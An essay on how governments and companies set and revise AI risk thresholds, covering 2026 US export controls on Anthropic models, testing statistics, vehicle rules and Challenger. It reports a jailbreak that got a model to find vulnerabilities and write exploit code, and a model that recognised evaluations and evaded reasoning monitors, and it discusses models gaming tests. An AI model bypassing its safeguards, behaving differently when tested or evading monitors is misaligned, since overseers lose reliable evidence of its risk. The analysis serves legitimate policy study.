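Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria, and that the public will have no chance to comment on them. Keeping some of the test secret makes sense, because a company could train a model to do badly on tasks it had seen. That reason is weaker for keeping the cut-off secret, and it does not apply to the procedure. The order lets companies ask the government whether a particular model is covered, which reduces their uncertainty.

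The Congressional Research Service listed three ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models: a major developer could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

### Two models go offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners for defensive computer security work.

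Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even an employee working in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

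The government feared that hostile actors could threaten national security by "jailbreaking" the models, meaning tricking them into ignoring their safeguards, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

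According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details, and the government had so far given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and disagreed that such a narrow finding justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

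On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

### What was the threshold?

Nobody had stated a threshold. The June order had given the NSA's director until about 1 August to define a covered model. Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting under different laws, set a threshold and applied it in the same letter.

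The laws he cited contain a graded principle but set no cut-off. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for such a risk, given what the models could reportedly do, but knew of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner in every country.

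The firm also doubted that the export laws reach this far. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. A bill now in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it went beyond the department's authority.

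The evidence looks weak if the standard is marginal risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the exploit. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used one of those instead. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are easy to repeat, and the company named the models.

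A better argument for the government's action is that a bypass is also evidence about the safeguards in general, and Amazon's researchers had found this one within three days of the release. A second bypass might have exposed the hacking abilities that only Mythos 5 was supposed to offer, and officials had no way to know how long that would take. But Anthropic said that government bodies, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. How much weight to give the bypass against that testing depends on how much harm would come from acting unnecessarily or from failing to act when needed, and the government published no reasoning on that.

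Three things changed before Fable 5 returned:

- Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases.
- CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".
- Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

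It is hard to tell which of these satisfied the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* credits the filter with ending the standoff, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* emphasises the commitments. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which could refer to either the filter or the commitments. Another company in the same position could not tell from this whether a 95% filter would have been enough, or a perfect filter without the commitments.

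The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users who had done nothing wrong bore part of the burden of the settlement.

After the episode, Anthropic proposed a scale that might have helped. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a system that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
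- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find out about it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. But the proposal doesn't set a score above which a company should withdraw a model, and the companies writing the proposal are the ones that would have to withdraw their models. Anthropic acknowledged that governments still have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

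The three roles were therefore hard to separate in June. Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic's, supplied the first assessment, and CAISI's came only after the models were offline. In most of the older systems, a formal assessment comes before the decision. A company that wants to build a reactor, for example, knows who will examine its application and what they will look for.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

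OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, openly in late June. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

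The process took 12 days and involved no legal order. OpenAI called it a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

That process was supposed to come from the framework required by the June order. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that officials had finished the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has access to the document, or whether participating companies can also share their models with foreign governments.

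Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, made similar complaints in August in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Smaller developers have a particular reason to object, because a company that was not shown the rules in August cannot design its next model to meet them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start.

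The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that if the criteria for a trusted partner stay private, an administration could give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party.

The definition of a frontier model adds to the uncertainty. The Center for American Progress quotes a definition covering models that "match or exceed" the most advanced models of the day, and notes that this makes the term a moving benchmark. Under this definition, a model could be covered in June but not in December because competitors had overtaken it, even though it was still as good at hacking. Anthropic avoided this problem in its threshold for new weapons by comparing each model with the AI of 2023.

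### Is this a licensing system?

The administration says that taking part in testing is voluntary, and the June order explicitly says it does not create a licence. The Congressional Research Service also sees the order as broadly continuing the federal preference for voluntary testing, but suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects other companies' willingness to comply.

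The Center for American Progress replies that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. It argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one. Every developer saw what happened to Anthropic, and OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks later. Before the export controls, Ropes & Gray had made the milder prediction that a voluntary scheme with wide participation tends to become an expected standard.

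For 18 days in June, the Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to have a licence for exports. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear, because OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway. But the government had just shown that it could take a competitor's product off the market within hours, which made its request difficult to refuse.

In one respect, the arrangement protected companies less than a licensing system would. An applicant for a drug approval or a reactor licence can read the legal standard, see what evidence the agency expects and challenge a refusal in court. OpenAI had only a request and the example of a company facing export controls to guide it. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, and objects mainly to the lack of rules.

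### The accord and the task force

In the autumn the administration moved further towards self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of several AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that developers should establish:

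1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

An auditor under the accord can report that a company's controls work as intended, but the accord doesn't set a level of risk at which a company should hold back a model. A developer with excellent monitoring and a very permissive threshold could pass the audit. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although according to the text, it may eventually make sense to make the measures law.

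The administration also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that Clayton would lead it and that it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027.

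The task force's first step was to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. One of Clayton's deputies, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

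Timely warnings would help officials decide when to act, and might have given them more than one report to rely on in June. But officials would still need to know what level of danger justifies withdrawing a model. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The companies would then write a common threshold instead of each writing its own.

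### Who could block a release under the proposed laws?

Several proposals in Congress would give federal power over AI models a firmer legal basis. They differ in who could stop a release and what that person would have to prove.

| Proposal | Who or what could stop a release | On what proof |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | The law itself, with fines of at least $1 million a day | The developer has not taken part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy |
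| Center for American Progress' recommendation to Congress | The president, temporarily | No fixed test, but the government would have to disclose its action, and courts and perhaps Congress could reverse it |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The government, through a court | Imminent catastrophic risk |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make testing compulsory but set no pass mark. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if tests showed it was alarmingly good at hacking. The Department of Energy would use the results to propose a permanent system to Congress.

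On 16 October, Politico published a version of Anthropic's draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because model evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on this was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

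Anthropic had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, and a court hearing would provide one. But it could be hard to show that a catastrophe is "imminent". If a model gave a competent team a working plan for a new virus, the team might still need 18 months in a laboratory to carry it out. The release would cause the catastrophe, but a judge might well decide that it was not imminent on the day of the hearing.

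Anthropic's draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas for medicines it falls on the company. If the evidence on a new model were evenly balanced, the draft would therefore allow its release.

The June episode shows how much these differences could matter. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to take the Amazon report to a judge, and Anthropic could have answered that Haiku 4.5 did the same thing. The government would probably have lost. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Anthropic could have kept selling Fable 5 as long as it had gone through the required testing. Under the temporary power the Center for American Progress recommends, the president could still have taken the model offline, but he would have had to disclose the action, and Anthropic could have challenged it in court.

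Other proposals focus on who does the testing. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan. The June order gave the leading role to the NSA, an intelligence agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would outline rules for transparency, assessment and security testing.

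OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has resources no company can copy, including classified intelligence and expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Yet the plan relies on private assessors, most of whom would have to start from nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. It also finds the blueprint vague on enforcement. OpenAI would hold developers liable for severe harms but states this only as a principle. A company that faces no veto and no clear liability can treat a bad test result as advice.

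Each of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

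## How much evidence shows that a system is on the right side of the line?

Once an authority has set a limit, someone has to show whether a system meets it. The rules must specify who produces the evidence, who bears the burden of proof, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

One party may produce the evidence, by running the tests and usually paying for them, while another bears the burden of proof and so loses if the evidence leaves the approver undecided. An American drug company does both. Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government would bear the burden of proof, but it would probably need the company's own test results to meet it. The consequences of losing can also differ. The FDA refuses the drug, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, and a harbour authority that licenses self-steering ferries could order another thousand trial crossings.

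The burden of proof also affects how thoroughly developers test. Small trials often give inconclusive results. If a developer has to prove that its model is safe, an inconclusive trial keeps the model off the market, so the developer has a reason to pay for a bigger one. If the government has to prove that the model is dangerous, the developer benefits from running a small trial or none at all.

An independent assessor could help judge the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June 2026 executive order because the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from AI developers, make the assessment while officials keep the final decision.

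### The rule of three

Even a generous and independent assessor has trouble with rare failures. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

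When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system's true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* trials without a failure would have less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The harbour authority's limit is 2 failures per 1,000 crossings, so a ferry would need 1,500 crossings without a failure to meet it with 95% confidence. If its steering failed once, it would need about 2,370 crossings in total.

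In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to automated cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no deadlier, a company would need

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure no more people than human drivers do.

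For the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the rule gives 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years to reach that total.

These calculations also assume that nothing changes during the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, Strigini agreed with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but pointed out that it assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. A company that updates its software every month can't simply add this month's miles to last year's.

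### Why testing alone is not enough

Strigini had worked on the problem long before automated cars were on the road. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe about software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the software, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

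*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the software therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of lasting a billion more. Someone who tests it for only 1,000 hours and is then confident about the next million must have been nearly that confident before the test.

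Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, and each fix can introduce a new fault.

Engineers have other evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that each source had limits:

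- A company may have a good record with its development method. If ten out of ten earlier products met the target, and we knew nothing else about the method, we should expect the eleventh to meet it with a probability of 11/12. That leaves an 8% chance of failure.
- Engineers can calculate the reliability of a system from that of its parts, but the calculation relies on the design being correct. Separate teams who write backup versions of a program also tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.
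- A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification. It can't show that the specification matches the real world.

Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini judged the improvement far too small. Even if engineers built software that failed only once in a billion hours, nobody would know until people had used it for a very long time. The guidance for airliner software therefore describes good engineering practice instead of setting numerical limits on software errors. Its writers had tried to set such limits but gave up because no method produced figures they could trust.

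### What a safety case adds

Another approach is to design the system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A designer who needed a lower risk had to add separate protection.

Suppose the harbour authority wants a ferry to be out of control at most once in a million crossings. Testing the whole ferry would take 3 million crossings without a failure. But if the ferry has a simple emergency stop that is separate from the steering computer, each part can fail up to once in 1,000 uses, and about 3,000 trials of each without a failure would roughly support that rate.

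As with an airliner's duplicate control channels, the calculation works only if the two parts fail independently, and the 6,000 trials don't show that they do. Engineers have to study the design to rule out a shared cause of failure, such as a common battery.

A safety case puts all of this in writing. It starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks that claim into smaller ones, such as "the emergency stop has its own power supply", and gives evidence for each. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Explicit claims also let a reviewer ask for specific evidence, such as the wiring diagram for the emergency stop's power supply.

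An argument of this kind is only as reliable as its weakest important step. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, note that engineers can rarely make such claims with certainty, and expect expert judgment to remain important. Even a little doubt can matter a great deal. If there is a 1% chance that the ferry's two parts share a fault, and a shared fault would disable both once in 1,000 crossings, that possibility alone contributes

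0.01 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

per crossing, which is ten times the authority's limit.

### Automated vehicles

Britain's standard for self-driving vehicles shows how a government can make a vague phrase specific enough to assess. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, that phrase was already the legal benchmark for human drivers. Parliament chose the standard, and the minister fills in the detail and must then have "particular regard" to the principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

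The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles. For example, a vehicle should obey traffic laws, respond to hazards "proactively", keep "safe margins" in bad weather, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group. The public consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

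Most of these principles still come in degrees, since an assessor has to decide how large a margin is safe on a wet road. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more definite version of the standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which would compare the system with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The British government also considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It left one out of the draft mainly because, for some years, British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets it. Police collision records also have gaps, and crash figures arrive only after the minister has had to decide. The government will instead judge driving behaviour before authorisation and report on the fleet's safety every year.

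The first global rules for fully automated driving take a similar approach. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives their effective date as January 2027. They require a vehicle to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", monitor it after it goes on sale, and report the findings.

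Like the British draft, the global rules set no numerical limit. According to the forum's record of its March 2026 session, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

Countries will apply the rules differently. In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The law firm Sidley predicted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States would almost certainly not copy the draft text into its own regulations. American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to argue that risk is reasonable is neither specific nor objective.

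#### What the road data show

The best evidence so far comes from the American robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated.

Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault, then estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By this method, its cars had 55 fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes compared with about 58 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 841 fewer crashes that caused any injury, an 82% reduction.

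Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. With three serious crashes, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is only about 13% of the human rate. But the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the British standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than the one Waymo used. If careful and competent drivers had half as many serious crashes as average drivers, they would have had about 29 over this distance, still far more than Waymo's three.

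The figures are weaker evidence about deaths, because Waymo's headline category combines deaths with serious injuries. They also cover several versions of the software and five American metropolitan areas. The British draft says any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and circumstances, so a minister could give only limited weight to data from Phoenix when deciding about London.

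Results for a single city can be much weaker. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figures for its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a statistically significant difference. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance. Even if Waymo had none, that would prove little, because human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

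Waymo could collect most of this evidence only by putting cars on public roads, so an authority that demanded 275 million miles before allowing any deployment would never have received them. Allowing deployment to gather the evidence exposes today's road users to a risk for the benefit of later ones. Strigini lists this among the ethical questions still to be discussed.

### Testing AI models

The road data are useful partly because they come from cars in normal use. Tests for dangerous abilities in an AI model are less like its eventual use. If testers fail to get a model to help with a cyberattack, that is weak evidence that it can't, because they may have asked badly, given it poor tools or stopped too soon. A successful attempt does show that the model has the ability.

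If 3,000 attempts to bypass a model's safeguards all fail, the rule of three implies that the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000. But an attacker can try something the testers never thought of, and can then share the method with others. Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5 came after thousands of hours of such testing.

#### A trial with 153 novices

Testers can make a trial more realistic by giving people a model and watching what they achieve. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, as described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The filters that normally block dangerous answers were switched off. Each novice had up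 to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that use many of the skills needed to make a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The result is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers planned the trial expecting success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

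Other results suggested that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

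An authority's response to the trial's main result would depend on who had the burden of proof. The trial would not be enough to restrict the models if the government had to show that they at least doubled novices' success, and it would not be enough to release them if the developers had to show that they did not.

The trial shows that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to complete difficult laboratory work, since 73 of the 77 failed. It can't show that later models are equally unhelpful, because models have improved a great deal since then and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out parts of a real project that might make success harder, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

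#### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves differently when it is being tested poses a further problem. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

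When a model recognises a test, the assessor can no longer assume that the model would behave as well in ordinary use, although it may not have changed its behaviour for the test. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 tests, and the assessor later finds signs that it recognised 2,700 of them. Only the other 300 clearly resemble ordinary use, so the upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the model also recognised some of those 300 without leaving any sign, the bound is higher still.

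Assessors can make tests look more like real work or monitor the model after release. Anthropic also plans to use interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, because it may reveal something its behaviour does not.

### A fixed test or a required argument?

An authority can base approval on a published test with a pass mark, as American vehicle standards often do, or on the developer's argument that the system is safe, as the new UN rules do.

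A fixed test is easier to apply consistently. The developer knows what to expect, and a competitor or a journalist can often repeat the test. Its errors come mostly from what it leaves out. A car could stop perfectly for the dummy on the test track and still fail to detect a child on a scooter, and a developer who knows the test can improve the score without making the car safer. A fixed test can also exclude a good design that nobody foresaw when writing it. The UN forum had to amend about 90 vehicle regulations to make them work for automated vehicles, including ones with no driver's controls.

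A required argument can adapt to a new design, but it is easier to get wrong without anyone noticing. Its writers want approval, so they tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion. A reviewer may check every claim and still miss a hazard the argument omits, or accept a bad assumption, such as Boeing's about how quickly pilots would react.

AI could make such arguments harder to trust. Anthropic's policy says that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, and recommends that analysts then consider whether those systems have manipulated the key evidence.

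Using both methods would reduce these errors. The harbour authority could require a safety case, pick out the claims that matter most, and test them in ways the ferry company has not seen. It should also decide beforehand what result would disprove each claim. For example, if the company says that the steering and the emergency stop are independent, an inspector could cut power to the steering during a trial crossing and refuse the licence if the emergency stop fails too.

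## How are thresholds revised?

Suppose a harbour authority raises its limit on a self-steering ferry's failures from 2 per 1,000 crossings to 3. It could have any of four reasons:

- Better knowledge of the risk: investigators have learned that most steering failures end harmlessly.
- Better measurement: new sensors record brief faults that the old ones missed, so a ferry that used to score 2 now scores 3.
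- Changed values: islanders now care more about having a late-night service.
- The cost of obeying: no operator can meet the old limit at a fare that passengers will pay.

Better knowledge or measurement can justify a new threshold without anyone accepting more harm than before. If the threshold changes because of values or cost, the authority has decided to accept more harm.

Outsiders can see the new number but usually have to take the reason for it on trust. Several reasons often apply at once, and the authority chooses which to emphasise. For example, when the FDA made one pivotal trial its default, its leaders cited both better knowledge of biology and lower costs. The data that would show which reason was decisive may also be confidential. Outsiders can still examine the pattern and timing of changes. Better knowledge should sometimes make a limit stricter, so a long run of changes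 in one direction is suspicious. A change made just before a case that would have failed the old limit is suspicious too.

### Fine particles: revision on a timetable

American air-quality law makes revision routine. Fine particles, or PM2.5, are specks of soot, dust and chemicals no more than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a limit "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and to review it at least every five years. A review has four main steps:

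1. EPA staff assess the studies that have appeared since the last review.
2. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, seven outside experts who include a doctor and a state pollution official, criticises the assessment and recommends a limit.
3. The head of the EPA proposes a decision, explains any important departure from the committee's advice, and invites public comments.
4. The EPA publishes a final decision and answers the significant comments. Opponents can then challenge it in a federal appeals court.

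Scientists have not found a level of fine particles below which nobody is harmed. In 1999 an appeals court therefore complained that the EPA had no principle for choosing one limit over another. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), holding that the word "requisite" in the Clean Air Act gave the agency enough guidance. It also held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets the limit.

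| Decision | Yearly limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | 24-hour limit | Advice on the yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 | 65 | Members disagreed about the number |
| 2006 | 15 | 35 | 13 to 14 |
| 2012 | 12 | 35 | 11 to 13 |
| 2020 | 12 | 35 | Members split over whether to tighten it |
| 2024 | 9 | 35 | Majority 8 to 10, minority 10 to 11 |

The EPA missed the five-year deadline three times in a row, but the procedure left a public record that others could use. In 2009 an appeals court sent back the 2006 yearly limit because the EPA had not adequately explained why 15 micrograms per cubic meter was strict enough.

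The experts also leave much to the agency's judgment. The EPA based its 2020 and 2024 decisions on largely the same research, with some newer studies added for the second. Under President Trump, the agency considered the evidence of harm below 12 too uncertain to act on, but under President Biden it considered that evidence strong enough. Both administrations also changed who gave the advice. The EPA disbanded a panel of particle specialists in 2018, dismissed the whole advisory committee in 2021, and did so again in January 2025.

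In November 2025 the EPA, again under Trump, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the limit of 9, arguing that the agency had skipped part of the review that the law requires. It also objected to the cost, which the law did not allow it to consider when choosing the number. A court order would let the EPA avoid the scientific review, proposal and public comments that a new rule requires. The limit of 9 remains the law unless a court strikes it down or the EPA completes a new rule.

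### Challenger: revision without a decision

A limit can also move without anyone deciding to move it. The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers did not expect the gas to damage the rings. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings.

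NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, kept flying and studied how much damage a ring could survive. By early 1984 they had calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and a test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. The standard, which had been no erosion, now allowed erosion up to a limit. In April 1985 gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in another joint. That ring failed to seal, and only the backup ring held. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches and waived it for each flight that followed.

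On the evening of 27 January 1986, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger below 53°F, the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers and dropped the limit. The engineers later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next day, killing all seven people on board.

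The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that records from earlier flights already showed more O-ring damage in cold conditions. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or lower had damaged O-rings, compared with three of about 20 warmer flights. The night before the launch, people had compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers followed their procedures, analysed each problem and found a reason to accept it. Each accepted problem then became the normal condition against which they judged the next. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". She rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

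The engineers did run tests, and a ring can be safe with a little damage, so some of this looks like ordinary learning. NASA had argued that a ring had a safety factor of three if gas burned it only a third as deep as it would take to break the seal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint. The tests showed how much damage a ring could take, but not why the damage was happening or how bad it might get in the cold.

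The EPA's opponents could read the new limit and sue over it, whereas nobody outside the shuttle programme could object to a new limit on erosion, because NASA recorded the change as a series of solved engineering problems.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its scaling policy eight times since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes. The board approves each change.

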